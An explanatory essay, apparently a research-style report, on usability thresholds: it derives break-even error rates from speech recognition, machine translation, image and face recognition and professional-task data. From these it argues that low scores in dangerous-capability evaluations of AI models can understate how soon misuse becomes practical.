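# Usability thresholds and why dangerous capabilities may look negligible until they are not

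## When an imperfect system becomes worth using

A usability threshold is the level of reliability at which using a system for a given purpose beats the user's best alternative. A speech recogniser that gets two words in five wrong is below the threshold for most people who need a transcript, because correcting the text would take them longer than typing it themselves. One that still gets one word in twenty wrong is well above it.

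The idea matters for AI safety because companies and governments rely heavily on tests to judge, before any harm occurs, whether an AI system could help someone mount a serious cyberattack or build a biological weapon. A system far too unreliable to help an attacker will do badly on such a test, but a system that is one improvement away from being useful may also do badly.

### Scores, steps and whole tasks

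A capability score is the number a test assigns to a system, such as the share of words a recogniser gets wrong or the share of programming tasks a model completes. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the purpose as finding out whether a system is approaching, or has passed, a level of capability that makes such harm possible. In some evaluations people attempt a difficult task with a model's help, while in others the model works alone. Testers may have to use only parts of a harmful task because running all of it would be unethical or too expensive.

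End-to-end success means completing a task from start to finish, and testers score it as yes or no. Partial credit counts the steps a system completed, even if it failed the task as a whole. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026), for example, presents a test in which AI agents (models that act through software tools) attempt practice hacking puzzles. Each puzzle has a fixed sequence of checkpoints, and an agent's score is the number it passes. An agent that passes six out of eight has made measurable progress, but its end-to-end success is still zero.

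Google DeepMind's researchers favour intermediate steps of this kind, which they call milestones, because a pass-or-fail score can hide gradual improvement. Partial credit can also mislead, because an agent can satisfy most items on a checklist and still commit one fatal violation. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) therefore pairs the share of items satisfied with an all-or-nothing score. Neither kind of score alone shows whether anybody would want to use the system, because that also depends on what the user would do without it.

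### The break-even point for a transcript

Transcription makes a convenient first case because every part of the work takes a measurable amount of time. Suppose someone needs a transcript of a recording N words long. Typing it from scratch takes T_scratch. Alternatively, a recogniser produces a draft, and the person reads the draft against the recording, which takes T_review, and corrects each wrong word, which takes t_fix. If the recogniser gets a fraction e of the words wrong, there are e·N words to correct, so the work with the system takes

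T_review + e·N·t_fix.

The draft is worth having when that comes to less than T_scratch. Setting the two equal and solving for e gives the break-even error rate:

e* = (T_scratch − T_review) / (N·t_fix).

If typing out a 1,000-word recording takes 1,500 seconds, reviewing a draft takes 400 and each correction takes 4, then e* = (1,500 − 400) / (1,000 × 4) = 27.5%.

| Error rate | Words to correct | Time with the system | Compared with typing |
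|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 400 | 2,000 seconds | 500 seconds lost |
| 27.5% | 275 | 1,500 seconds | no difference |
| 20% | 200 | 1,200 seconds | 300 seconds saved |
| 5% | 50 | 600 seconds | 900 seconds saved |
| 1% | 10 | 440 seconds | 1,060 seconds saved |

The inputs are made up, but the result is close to an experimental finding. *The effects of automatic speech recognition quality on human transcription latency* (2016) reports two studies of transcribers recruited online. Starting from a machine draft was worse than starting from scratch unless the error rate was under about 30%. The paper also suggests that transcribers may not notice when a draft is too poor to help, whereas the formula assumes that users know how good the system is.

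Each percentage point of error adds 40 seconds of correction in every row of the table, including around the break-even point of 27.5%. A recogniser with 28% errors wastes 20 seconds and one with 27% saves 20 seconds, a difference nobody would notice. But a sensible user's decision changes abruptly, from never using the 28% system to using the 27% system every time. Someone who tracked only how often people used recognisers would therefore see nothing for years and then a sudden start, even though the time saved followed a straight line.

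Software development offers a rough parallel. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had found that AI tools available in early 2025 made experienced open-source developers take 19% longer over their tasks. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% less, though the confidence intervals for both estimates include no effect. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and some potential participants declined to take part. METR regards the new figures as very weak evidence for the size of the speedup because these refusals removed the tasks on which AI probably helped most. It had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. The change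 in behaviour is therefore much easier to see than the change in speed, as the transcription example would suggest, though the study cannot show that the underlying benefit grew smoothly.

### When nobody checks

The calculation so far assumes that a person reads every draft. Once drafts are good enough, reading them takes most of the user's time. At 1% errors, review takes 400 of the 440 seconds, so the user may consider skipping it.

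If each wrong word left in the transcript later causes someone an average of one minute of confusion, using the draft unread wastes 60 seconds per error, while correcting it takes 400 seconds of review plus 4 seconds per error. Unchecked use therefore takes less time when the error rate is below 400 / (1,000 × 56), or about 0.7%. One user with one recording thus has two usability thresholds, and the unchecked-use threshold is nearly forty times stricter than the corrected-use threshold.

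Speech recognition is used both with and without human correction. *Error rate 7.4 percent in speech recognition-assisted notes* (Medical Xpress, 2018) reports on 217 notes dictated by doctors. The error rate was 7.4% in the recogniser's drafts, 0.4% after a transcriptionist corrected them, and 0.3% in the signed notes. The drafts were evidently worth correcting, though not accurate enough to file as they were. Live television captions often reach viewers uncorrected. For these, *The accuracy of automatic and human live captions in English* (Romero-Fresco and Fresno) applies a minimum of 98% accuracy, on a scale that weights each error by how badly it misleads the viewer.

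Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, derives the unchecked-use threshold in a more general form. A draft contains an error that matters with probability q. If there is one, a person looking for it takes κ minutes on average to find it. Repairing it costs R minutes, and missing it costs c minutes later. Now consider the first minute of checking. It turns up an error with a probability of roughly q/κ, and each error caught saves c − R minutes. The minute pays for itself only if q(c − R)/κ is greater than 1, so checking is worthwhile only while q is above

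q† = κ / (c − R).

With κ at 5 minutes, R at 10 and c at 600 (an error that takes ten hours to undo), the threshold is about 0.85%. This crossing is gradual too. In Lijo's model the best amount of checking is κ·ln(q/q†), where q is the chance that a draft is wrong and q† is the threshold. That comes to about 12 minutes when one draft in ten is wrong, less than a minute when one in a hundred is, and none at 0.85%. Until the error rate falls to that level, better drafts shorten the work but don't improve the finished product, because a careful checker stops once the chance of a remaining error has fallen to 0.85%, however good the draft was to begin with.

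Real checkers may change how much they check more abruptly. Lijo had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, review briefs that quoted figures from company accounts, and told it how often the drafts were wrong and the cost of each check and each missed error. At those costs, checking everything was worthwhile above an error rate of 4.5%. When told the rate was 2%, the model checked nothing in three out of four reviews. At 5% it checked every line in 54% of reviews, and from 10% upwards it always did. Average effort rose fairly smoothly with the error rate, but in 96% of individual reviews the model checked either every line or none. This is thin evidence about people, since it comes from one model following costs in its instructions, but it shows how a smooth average can consist almost entirely of all-or-nothing decisions.

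The experiment also shows that the decision depends on what the checker believes the error rate to be. When the model was told that 3% of drafts were wrong and the true rate was 30%, wrong figures survived in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it was told the true rate. Finding out the true rate takes many checks. Lijo calculates that about 352 drafts must be checked without a failure to establish, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 0.85%. Users can therefore start relying on a system too early or too late, so actual use is only a rough guide to where the threshold lies.

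### What moves the threshold

Checking often takes the most time. If reviewing the transcript took 800 seconds instead of 400, the break-even error rate would fall from 27.5% to 17.5%. If it took 1,500, even a perfect recogniser would not be worth using in this way, because confirming that the transcript had no errors would take as long as typing it.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, makes a similar calculation for professional work. The researchers collected tasks from experts in 44 occupations and asked other experts to compare a model's result with a professional's, without telling them which was which. In a subset of 220 tasks, a professional needed 404 minutes on average, and reviewing a model's attempt took 109 minutes. The win rate, w, is the share of attempts that experts preferred to the human's work. If the professional redoes every losing attempt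 from scratch, the expected time is the model's running time, plus the review, plus (1 − w) times 404 minutes. For a model that runs for four or five minutes, this equals the time the professional would need without the model when the win rate is about 28%.

The models they tested fell on both sides of that line. GPT-4o had a win rate of 12.5% and would have cut a professional's speed to 0.87 times normal, even though it produced its answers 327 times faster than a person. The others would all have helped slightly: o4-mini (29.1%) by a factor of 1.02, o3 (35.2%) by 1.08 and GPT-5 (39.0%) by 1.12. All four are now old models, but they show that AI can go from slowing professionals down to speeding them up without a large jump in the benefit. These speeds were calculated from measured quantities, not observed in people at work, and the calculation probably sets the bar too high. When GPT-5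 lost, graders most often judged its work acceptable but weaker than the human's, and a professional would presumably fix such a draft instead of throwing it away.

In this calculation, allowing several attempts does not make an unreliable model useful, because each attempt needs another 109-minute review. The break-even win rate stays the same, and retries increase the slowdown from a model below it and the speedup from a model above it. With repeated attempts, GPT-4o drops from 0.87 to 0.46 times normal speed, and GPT-5 rises from 1.12 to 1.39.

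The break-even win rate would fall to about 1.4% if an automatic test could check within a minute whether an attempt had worked. A model that failed 98 times in 100 would take about 275 minutes, on average, to produce a success, assuming its attempts are independent, and the professional would still save time by using it. The usability threshold can therefore be very low for tasks where success is obvious and failure has only minor consequences.

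The usability threshold can be very high where failure does serious harm. Patwardhan and colleagues leave catastrophic mistakes out of their analysis, though experts classed about 3% of GPT-5's losing attempts as catastrophic. Lijo weighs time saved against mistakes in an earlier experiment with management consultants, using a task that the researchers had chosen because the model handled it badly. Consultants working alone took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time, while a group with GPT-4 and some training in its use took 26.2 minutes and was right 60% of the time. Dividing the 11.5 minutes saved by the 24.5-percentage-point rise in errors gives about 47 minutes, so the tool saved time overall only if a wrong answer took less than that to correct, a condition that very little serious consulting work can meet.

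The user's alternative matters as much as the system does. Stanford News (2016) described an experiment in which people entered short English phrases on a phone three times faster by speaking than by typing, and with fewer errors. Typing on a phone is slow, so speech input could be worth using there while a fast typist at a desk had little reason to switch. In the transcription example, someone who types half as fast (3,000 seconds) but corrects errors at the same speed would break even at a 65% error rate. If their corrections also take twice as long, they would break even at only 32.5%, so a slow typist gains less than you might expect from their typing speed alone. A person with no alternative will put up with almost any system that helps.

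### Many users, many thresholds

Thresholds differ between people because their alternatives differ, as do the time and effort they need to use the system. Five people who review and correct at the same speeds as before, but who need 600, 1,000, 1,400, 1,800 and 2,200 seconds to type the transcript, have break-even error rates of 5%, 15%, 25%, 35% and 45%. If a recogniser starts at 50% errors and improves by ten percentage points a year, nobody uses it at first. The slowest typist starts using it at 40%, and the number of users rises to two at 30%, three at 20% and four at 10%. The fastest typist waits until errors fall below 5%. Total use therefore climbs steadily, even though each person switches suddenly.

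If all five typed at the same speed, they would all switch in the same year. Adoption can therefore look gradual or sudden at the same rate of technical progress, depending on how much users' thresholds vary. The same holds within one person's work, since for most people a system helps with some tasks long before it helps with others.

Figures on the use of AI at work look more like the gradual case. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI tools made their work 1.3 times as valuable as it would otherwise have been in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. They made the first estimate in retrospect, and METR has reasons to think the estimates are too high. OpenAI found that weekly requests to its frontier models per active business user rose 3.5-fold between April and November, with technical departments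 leading (Newsroom America, December 2026).

Variation in users' thresholds is less reassuring when the use is harmful. The middle of the adoption curve matters most for ordinary products, but for an attack that could kill many people, the most important date may be when the first capable person finds the system worth using, and total use would still be close to zero then.

### Parity, technical jumps and danger

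A system can reach the usability threshold before it reaches parity, the point at which it does as well as a human. In the GDPval calculation, the break-even win rate was about 28%, far below the 50% at which experts would prefer the model's work as often as the professional's. But a system as accurate as a good typist may still not be worth using if its mistakes are harder to spot than the typist's.

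Nor does crossing the threshold require a jump in the technology. The research group AI Impacts, in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, measures a jump, or discontinuity, by the number of years of earlier progress that would have produced the same gain. Chess programs made a jump of a bit over five years in 2007. Jumps of more than about ten years seem to be rare in any technology, and the group had verified only around five. A recogniser that improves by exactly one point every year involves no discontinuity in this sense, and it still crosses 27.5% in some particular year. (Researchers have also debated whether language models acquire some "emergent" abilities suddenly as they grow, which is a question about the capability score, whereas a usability threshold can exist however smoothly the score rises.)

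A danger threshold, the capability level at which severe harm becomes possible or much easier, is different from the point at which a system becomes worth using. Companies usually call it a capability threshold, which *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) defines as the level at which a capability becomes dangerous and makes the threat more likely to materialise. A would-be attacker might find a system worth using because it saves an afternoon's reading, even if it doesn't make severe harm any more likely. But where attempts take little effort or money and one success is enough, the danger threshold might lie at a reliability too low for any paying customer to accept. Developers who want time to react need a warning threshold set some distance below the danger threshold.

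### Payoff thresholds

In the same article, first published in 2018 and last revised in 2020, AI Impacts discussed an idea closely related to the usability threshold. The article reviews reasons to expect a discontinuity around the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. One reason, which AI Impacts calls "payoff thresholds", is that smooth technical progress may still produce a sudden change in something people care about, such as economic value or the ability to take over the world. For example, boats might improve steadily for generations until one can reach the next island.

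AI Impacts answers with an economic argument. If guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets travelled faster than 500 metres per second, manufacturers would be willing to spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Buyers would get a far better gun at a far higher price, so bullet speed would jump but value for money would rise only modestly. The group's one supporting case is nuclear weapons, which brought a leap in explosive power per unit of mass but no obvious leap in cost-effectiveness. AI Impacts concludes that the payoff argument "currently seems weak".

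A variant of this argument is that a system slightly worse than people may be worth little but become worth a great deal once it is slightly better than them. AI Impacts replies that humans differ widely in skill and that the gap between human and machine varies from task to task. This is the same point as the example of the five typists, and it seems right for the economy as a whole.

The reply about guns is less convincing for misuse. It works only if the person who gains from crossing the threshold also paid to reach it, so that the cost uses up most of the gain. Someone who misuses a general-purpose model has not paid to develop it. The developer was improving the model for programmers and office workers, and sells it at a price that suits them. If the model becomes useful to an attacker along the way, the attacker gets that benefit almost free.

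A transcript that is nine-tenths right has most of the value of a perfect one, which is why the benefit in the table grows smoothly. A boat that covers nine-tenths of the distance, however, has not got anyone across. The rest of the argument depends on how far harmful uses resemble one or the other. An attacker who saves time on each of twenty steps is like the transcriber, while one who needs all twenty steps to work, and cannot repair any of them, is like the sailor.

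AI Impacts called its question open, but others expect thresholds to matter. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that feedback loops commonly produce threshold effects, and that AI systems that build smarter AI systems would form such a loop. That argument is about AI progress speeding up, whereas the argument about usability requires only steady progress.

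### The argument in four steps

1. For a given purpose and a given user, there is a level of reliability below which a system is not worth using, because the user's best alternative is better.
2. The reliability of AI systems improves steadily, so a system that is below this level today can pass it within one or two further improvements.
3. Harmful uses follow the same pattern as ordinary ones: people who want to cause harm also have alternatives, and they ignore a system until it beats them.
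4. Therefore little harmful use today, together with near-zero end-to-end success in dangerous-capability evaluations, is weak evidence about what the next model will make possible.

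## How speech and image recognition became useful

Speech recognition is a good historical check on the first two steps of the argument. Researchers have scored recognisers on similar recordings for three decades, and several teams have measured how accurate a transcript must be before it helps anybody. Image recognition has an equally long record of scores but much less evidence about users.

### Thirty years of word error rates

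The standard capability score for speech is the word error rate. Testers compare the machine's transcript with a careful human one, the reference, and count the words the machine got right (C), replaced with another word (S), left out (D) or added (I). The rate is

WER = (S + D + I) / (C + S + D).

Word error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of words in the reference transcript. Words that the recogniser adds count as errors but don't lengthen the reference, so a very bad recogniser can score above 100%. Every error has the same weight, whether the recogniser writes "was" for "is" or gets the name of a drug wrong.

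The best-known test uses Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations between strangers who discuss an assigned topic. *Speech recognition by machines and humans* (Lippmann, 1997) reports that the first error rates on it were about 67% and that a later system's was 43%, compared with 4% for human transcribers. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) reports an error rate of 14% "just a few years" earlier.

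| Date | Machine error rate on Switchboard |
|---|---|
| 1994 | about 67% |
| 1996 | 43% |
| Early 2010s | 14% |
| 2015 | 8.0% |
| 2016 | 5.8% |
| 2017 | 5.1% |
| 2022 | 4.3% |

The figures from the 1990s come from different Switchboard conversations than the later ones, which all use a test set from 2000.

Microsoft announced in 2016 that its system had matched people at transcribing the recorded phone conversations in the Switchboard test. To measure human performance, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, added the test recordings to the weekly workload of a commercial transcription firm. The firm's staff got 5.9% of the words wrong, and Microsoft's system got 5.8% wrong. Saon and colleagues, at IBM, doubted the human figure and commissioned their own transcribers, the best of whom got only 5.1% wrong after a colleague had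 checked the work. They also pointed out that 36 of the 40 speakers in the test appear in the training data. On more casual calls between friends and relatives, IBM's system got 10.3% of the words wrong and its best transcriber got 6.8% wrong. eWeek's *Microsoft Speech Recognition Tech Sets New Record* (2017) reported that Microsoft's system had reached 5.1% on Switchboard that year.

The reference transcripts also contained mistakes. Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022) had a linguist correct them and fixed some odd scoring rules, which cut the record word error rate from 4.3% to 2.3% (*Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*). The disagreement over whether the human error rate is 5.9% or 5.1% was therefore about a 0.8-point difference, smaller than the 2-point drop from correcting the transcripts and scoring rules.

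The error rate on Switchboard fell at an uneven pace. It halved about every eight years on average between 1996 and 2015, then fell by more than a third in two years. Because the series has so few points before 2015, there could also have been long periods when nothing improved.

A single series also doesn't show how much the error rate depends on the recording. Lippmann describes an experiment in which people held a conversation and later read out a transcript of it. The recogniser got 52.6% of the words wrong in the conversation and 28.8% wrong in the reading. In the late 1990s, systems for broadcast news made far fewer errors than those for telephone calls. *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) gives a best error rate of 13.5% for broadcast news, down from 16.2% the year before.

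*Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares 86 systems on material that includes meetings, company earnings calls, audiobooks and talks. As of March 2026, the best average word error rate was 5.42% on short English clips and 7.32% on longer recordings. Both figures are higher than the 5.1% that Microsoft reached on Switchboard in 2017, but they cover a much wider range of speech, and most of the systems are free to download.

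### How accurate a transcript has to be

Munteanu, Penn and colleagues (2006), in *Measuring the acceptable word error rate of machine-generated webcast transcripts*, looked for the usability threshold of lecture transcripts. They had 48 people each answer questions using recorded lectures under four conditions: with a perfect transcript, one with 25% errors, one with 45% errors, and no transcript. Performance and satisfaction both fell linearly as errors rose. People found the transcripts with 45% errors unsatisfactory, and the researchers concluded that 25% or fewer would be acceptable.

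The experiment tested nothing between 25% and 45%, so the break-even point could lie anywhere in that range, although 25% is often read as the threshold itself. The straight line is more informative because it shows that viewers gained a little from each improvement, just as the typist does in the break-even calculation.

Live captions give readers less time to work out a wrong word. *Effects of Automated Transcription Quality on Non-native Speakers' Comprehension* (Pan, Jiang and colleagues, 2009) tested how well Chinese students understood English videos. In a pilot with six participants, people understood less with captions containing 35% errors than with no captions. In the main experiment, with 24 students, captions with 20% errors helped slightly, though the effect fell just short of statistical significance. Captions with 10% errors clearly helped.

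Pan and colleagues also estimated the error rates of speech recognisers at the time. Rates were under 10% for a native speaker close to the microphone on a narrow subject, 20–25% for broadcast news and conversation, and often more than 30% for lectures and meetings. Recognisers were therefore accurate enough to caption some speakers, but their captions of others could confuse the audience.

The transcription experiment mentioned earlier, which found a threshold of about 30%, tested error rates on a finer scale. In *The effects of automatic speech recognition quality on human transcription latency*, Yashesh Gaur and colleagues divided 160 online workers into ten groups of 16. One group typed one-minute clips of TED talks from scratch. The other nine edited machine drafts, with error rates ranging from 15% to 55% across the groups. The researchers produced the worse drafts by making a real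 recogniser search less thoroughly, so the mistakes were typical of such systems. Workers had to submit transcripts with an error rate below 10%.

Workers took longer as the error rate rose to about 45%, then less time as it rose further, because they began to give up on the draft. When more than half the words were wrong, 42.5% of workers deleted large parts of the text and started again, compared with 7.1% when the error rate was under 30%. Between 30% and 45%, many people kept working on a draft that was slowing them down. In a follow-up with 16 participants who each saw drafts of varying quality, Gaur and colleagues found that people who had seen good drafts were less willing to abandon bad ones.

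These workers had a usability threshold, as step 1 requires, but they misjudged it by about 15 percentage points. The experimenters gave them the draft, so they had not chosen to use a recogniser.

Other uses tolerate far more errors. Pan and colleagues cite a study of spoken travel booking in which callers could, on average, still complete the task when the system got half their words wrong, partly because it could ask again. The 2006 tutorial *Spoken Document Retrieval and Browsing* describes tests on 500 hours of broadcast news in which searches of machine transcripts worked almost as well as searches of human ones, even at fairly high error rates. Important words tend to recur in a news story, so a recogniser that misses one mention will often catch another.

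| Use | Alternative | Highest error rate at which the system helped |
|---|---|---|
| Booking a flight by voice | not stated | about 50% |
| Answering questions about a recorded lecture | no transcript | between 25% and 45% |
| Correcting a draft | typing from scratch | about 30% |
| Following live speech in a second language | no captions | about 20% |

### Is 99% a game changer?

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, had a much stricter threshold in mind than any of these. In CIO's *Future of mobile, IoT driven by speech recognition*, he says that people seldom use a recogniser that gets one word in 20 wrong because it is so annoying. He calls 99% accuracy "a game changer" and predicts that people will use speech recognition all the time as accuracy rises from 95% to 99% and beyond. In Scientific American's *When Will Speech-Recognition Software Finally Be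 Good Enough?* (2020), audio producer Wade Roush similarly complains that cleaning up a transcript that is 94% accurate can take almost as long as typing it by hand.

Roush's complaint seems to contradict Gaur's experiment, where drafts five times as bad still saved time. A Spanish study supplies the numbers needed to compare them. Valor Miró, Silvestre-Cerdà and colleagues (2015), in *Efficiency and usability study of innovative computer-aided transcription strategies*, logged university lecturers as they corrected machine transcripts of their own videos. A correct word took 1.37 seconds to check, and an incorrect one took 4.39 seconds to check and fix. Speakers in the test videos said about 2.66 words a second. If a fraction e of the words are wrong, correcting the transcript therefore takes roughly

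(1.37 + 3.02e) × 2.66 = 3.64 + 8.02e

times the length of the recording. For a batch of videos with 19.5% errors this comes to 5.2, which is also what the researchers measured.

In this formula, the break-even error rate depends heavily on typing speed. A transcriber who needs six times the length of the recording to type it from scratch breaks even at 29% errors, close to Gaur's result. One who needs five times the length breaks even at 17%, and one who needs 4.1 times at 6%, which is Roush's situation. A reasonably fast typist who corrects at the lecturers' pace would therefore save no time with a 94% accurate draft, and anyone who can type a recording in less than 3.64 times its length would save none even with a perfect one.

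This reconciliation is only rough, since a fast typist probably also corrects faster than a lecturer. The formula fails at high error rates too. The lecturers' colleagues had needed 10.1 times the length of a video to transcribe it from scratch, which would put their break-even point at 80% errors, but nobody would try to correct a draft with that many. Valor Miró and colleagues had data mostly for error rates of 20–25%, and Gaur's workers lost patience at higher rates.

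Ng's claim that 99% accuracy is a game changer is about people who don't want to correct anything, and for them it may well be true. Going from 95% to 99% removes four errors out of five. If errors are independent, someone who dictates a ten-word message and sends it unread has a 90% chance of sending it without errors, up from 60%. The same improvement makes almost no difference to a professional transcriber who checks every word, since it cuts the work from 4.04 to 3.72 times the length of the recording, a saving of 8%.

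Valor Miró and colleagues also tested a middle course, in which lecturers checked only the words with the lowest recogniser confidence scores. This cut the lecturers' time to 2.2 times the length of the video but left 8% of the words wrong. In 22 of 40 videos, the lecturers switched back to reading everything because they cared more about having a perfect transcript under their own name than about saving time.

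In *Lost in Transcription*, Kadoma, Shrivastava and Naaman (2026) showed people talks by speakers with various accents, with either accurate or faulty subtitles. Viewers who saw faulty subtitles rated both the talk and the speaker lower, whatever the accent. A video platform that skips correction saves money, while its speakers get the lower ratings. The unchecked-use threshold therefore depends on who sets it, and a platform will probably set it lower than its speakers would.

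### Phones and prices

Speech recognition came into everyday use before it matched human performance on Switchboard. Lippmann wrote in 1997 that commercial recognisers had succeeded in only a few narrow areas, and that many researchers expected widespread use only once machines came close to human performance. Those researchers turned out to be wrong. When Huang, Baker and Reddy published *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* in 2014, Apple's Siri and voice search from Google and Microsoft had already reached the public, but the three researchers were still asking when something closer to human-level performance would arrive.

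Phones explain much of this. Typing on a phone is slow, so a recogniser could be useful there at a lower accuracy. Error rates also fell as people began using phones, because one person speaking close to the microphone, often to make a short request, is easier to recognise than a telephone conversation between strangers. Switchboard results would not show either change.

Parity seems to have changed little. Four years after Microsoft announced it, Roush thought that fast, free and decent transcription was as far away as ever. Yet Roush was also using automatic services every day, and was pleased that they kept getting faster and cheaper. This daily use is better evidence than the complaint, and it shows that the drafts were worth having, if only barely.

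Price probably explains the use of transcription services better than the last few points of accuracy do. Faria and colleagues tested four commercial speech recognisers on the Switchboard test. The recognisers cost 3 to 7 cents a minute and had error rates between 4.5% and 9.7%. Human services cost $0.79 to $2.75 a minute. The two more accurate human services had error rates of 4.3% and 4.8%, and the other two had 12% and 13%, largely because their transcribers left words out. A customer could get roughly human accuracy for less than a tenth of the price.

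Lower prices would not have made the speech recognisers of 1996 useful. They got 43% of words wrong, so correcting a transcript would have taken more time than the transcript saved, even if the software had been free. Accuracy had to reach the usability threshold first, and price then determined how many people used the technology. Using more training data was one of the main ways developers improved accuracy.

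For speech, step 1 holds up well. Step 2 needs a qualification, because "within one or two further improvements" describes crossing a single threshold, and speech recognition crossed several, one at a time, over decades. The available data on use come from dates too far apart to show whether any one group of users switched abruptly.

### The ImageNet years

The main test of image recognition in the 2010s was an annual competition based on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Systems had to sort pictures into 1,000 categories and could make five guesses per picture. A system's top-5 error was the share of pictures for which all five guesses were wrong.

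| Year | Best top-5 error | Fall from the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | – |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 29% |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 43% |
| 2015 | 3.6% | 47% |
| 2016 | 3.0% | 16% |
| 2017 | 2.3% | 25% |

(The 2012 winners also entered a version trained on extra pictures, which had 15.3% errors.)

The 2012 drop came from a change of method. A University of Toronto team entered a deep neural network that learned its own visual features from over a million labelled pictures, while its rivals relied on features that people had designed. The runner-up had an error rate of about 26%, so without the Toronto entry there would have been no progress that year. At the previous year's pace of 2.4 percentage points, the gain was equal to about four years of progress. That is well short of the ten years or more that AI Impacts treats as rare, though a single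 earlier interval is a weak basis for a trend.

After 2012 almost everyone used neural networks, and the error rate fell fairly steadily. The improvements of 2014 and 2015 were proportionally larger than that of 2012. The 2012 result therefore marked a change in the rate of progress more than in the level of error. Someone extrapolating from 2010 and 2011 would have expected an error rate of about 16% in 2015, more than four times the real figure.

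At least one product soon followed. In May 2013 Google let people search their own unlabelled photographs for things like "beach" or "dog", using a network modelled on the Toronto entry. The best ImageNet systems were still wrong more than a tenth of the time, even with five guesses. But the search was useful despite its errors, because users could quickly skip a wrong picture and the alternative was to scroll through thousands of photographs.

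Google Photos, which included this kind of search, launched in May 2015 and had 100 million monthly users within five months. It also offered free, unlimited storage to people whose phones were filling up with pictures. Many of them would presumably have joined without any image recognition, so the service's growth should not be credited to the error rate.

### Faces at the border and in police files

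Face recognition has better records of who used it and when. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested commercial systems for more than two decades. In one test, which resembles a police search, the system gets a photograph and must find the same person in a large database. The best system failed in 5% of searches in 2010, 4% in 2014 and 0.2% in 2018. The twentyfold drop after 2014 came as developers adopted the kind of neural network that had won ImageNet.

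Police and border agencies adopted face recognition early. The sheriff's office in Pinellas County, Florida, began using it in 2001. The FBI started a pilot of its own search system in 2011 and put it into full operation in April 2015. Australia opened automated passport gates that compared faces in 2007, and US border officials began testing face recognition on departing passengers in Atlanta in 2016.

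Two neighbouring police forces in Florida show why a single score could not have predicted whether face recognition would be useful. In 2001, Pinellas County began using the technology, and police in Tampa connected it to street cameras in a nightlife district. Tampa police gave it up two years later without having made an arrest from it. Pinellas officers mostly compared photographs of people with booking photographs, where the subject faces the camera in good light, while the Tampa system had to pick out wanted people from passing crowds. Face recognition was above the usability threshold for comparing photographs but still far below it for searching crowds.

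The FBI could set modest requirements for the same reason that Google could. Its face recognition system returned a list of up to 50 candidates, and in the bureau's own tests the right person was on the list 86% of the time. A search that fails one time in seven is still worth running if a trained examiner looks at every candidate and the alternative is to go through millions of photographs by hand. Someone who expected police to use face recognition only once its scores were near-perfect would have been wrong by more than ten years.

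Face searches still needed that examiner even as error rates fell. NIST found in 2019 that many systems produced false matches 10 to 100 times more often for some demographic groups than for others, a difference that an average score hides. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams after a face search wrongly matched his driving-licence photograph to a shoplifter on a security video. In a 2024 settlement, the department agreed to stop arresting people based solely on a face recognition match.

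## Machine translation and the case for gradual usefulness

A small gain in the quality of machine translation seems to have had a large economic effect. Translation also provides the best evidence that usefulness rises gradually. Researchers have timed people correcting machine translations since the 1960s, so the record is longer than the one for transcripts.

### Correcting Russian in 1966

In the 1960s the US government asked a group of scientists, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), whether to keep funding machine translation. Part of the committee's 1966 report compares translating from scratch with correcting a machine's draft, known as post-editing.

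The committee's appendix *Translation Versus Postediting of Machine Translation* describes the experiment, in which 23 translators each translated one passage from a Russian book on cybernetics and post-edited a machine translation of another. They averaged 8.7 words a minute at both tasks, so the machine was at the break-even point for the average translator.

The effect varied widely between translators, however. The four fastest slowed from 16.3 words a minute to 10.4 when they had to correct machine output, while the four slowest sped up from 5.3 to 8.5, a gain of about 60%. (The committee gives 37%, apparently because it divided by the new speed instead of the old one.) Some of this contrast is probably a statistical artefact, because each person translated only one passage, and anyone who happened to be unusually fast on it would tend to look slower on the next. Still, correcting speeds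 varied much less than translating speeds, so whether the machine helped depended largely on how fast a person was without it. An evaluator who looked only at the average would have concluded that the system made no difference.

Whether machine aid saved money also depended on the alternative. In *Machine-Aided Translation at Mannheim and Luxembourg*, the committee puts the cost of the US Air Force's machine-aided translations at $36 per 1,000 Russian words, compared with $40 for the Air Force's own translators working without the machine and $33 for outside contractors. The committee saw no pressing need for machine translation, and Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, writes that the committee's report ended substantial US funding for about twenty years.

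The committee also considered people who read the machine's output uncorrected. *The Present State of Machine Translation* cites a test in which readers of physics papers worked 21% more slowly with raw output than with a human translation, and their comprehension was 29% lower. The committee took this as a sign of failure. But the test did not compare raw output with having no translation at all, which was the alternative for a physicist who knew no Russian and had nobody to translate the paper. That physicist might well have found the raw output worth having in 1966.

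### BLEU and the move to neural networks

Timing translators is slow and expensive, so developers usually rely on an automatic capability score called BLEU, which measures how much a machine's translation overlaps with a human one. The formula is

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4).

Here p₁ is the share of single words in the machine's translation that also appear in the human reference, p₂ is the same share for two-word sequences, and so on up to four words. BP is a penalty for translations shorter than the reference. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100.

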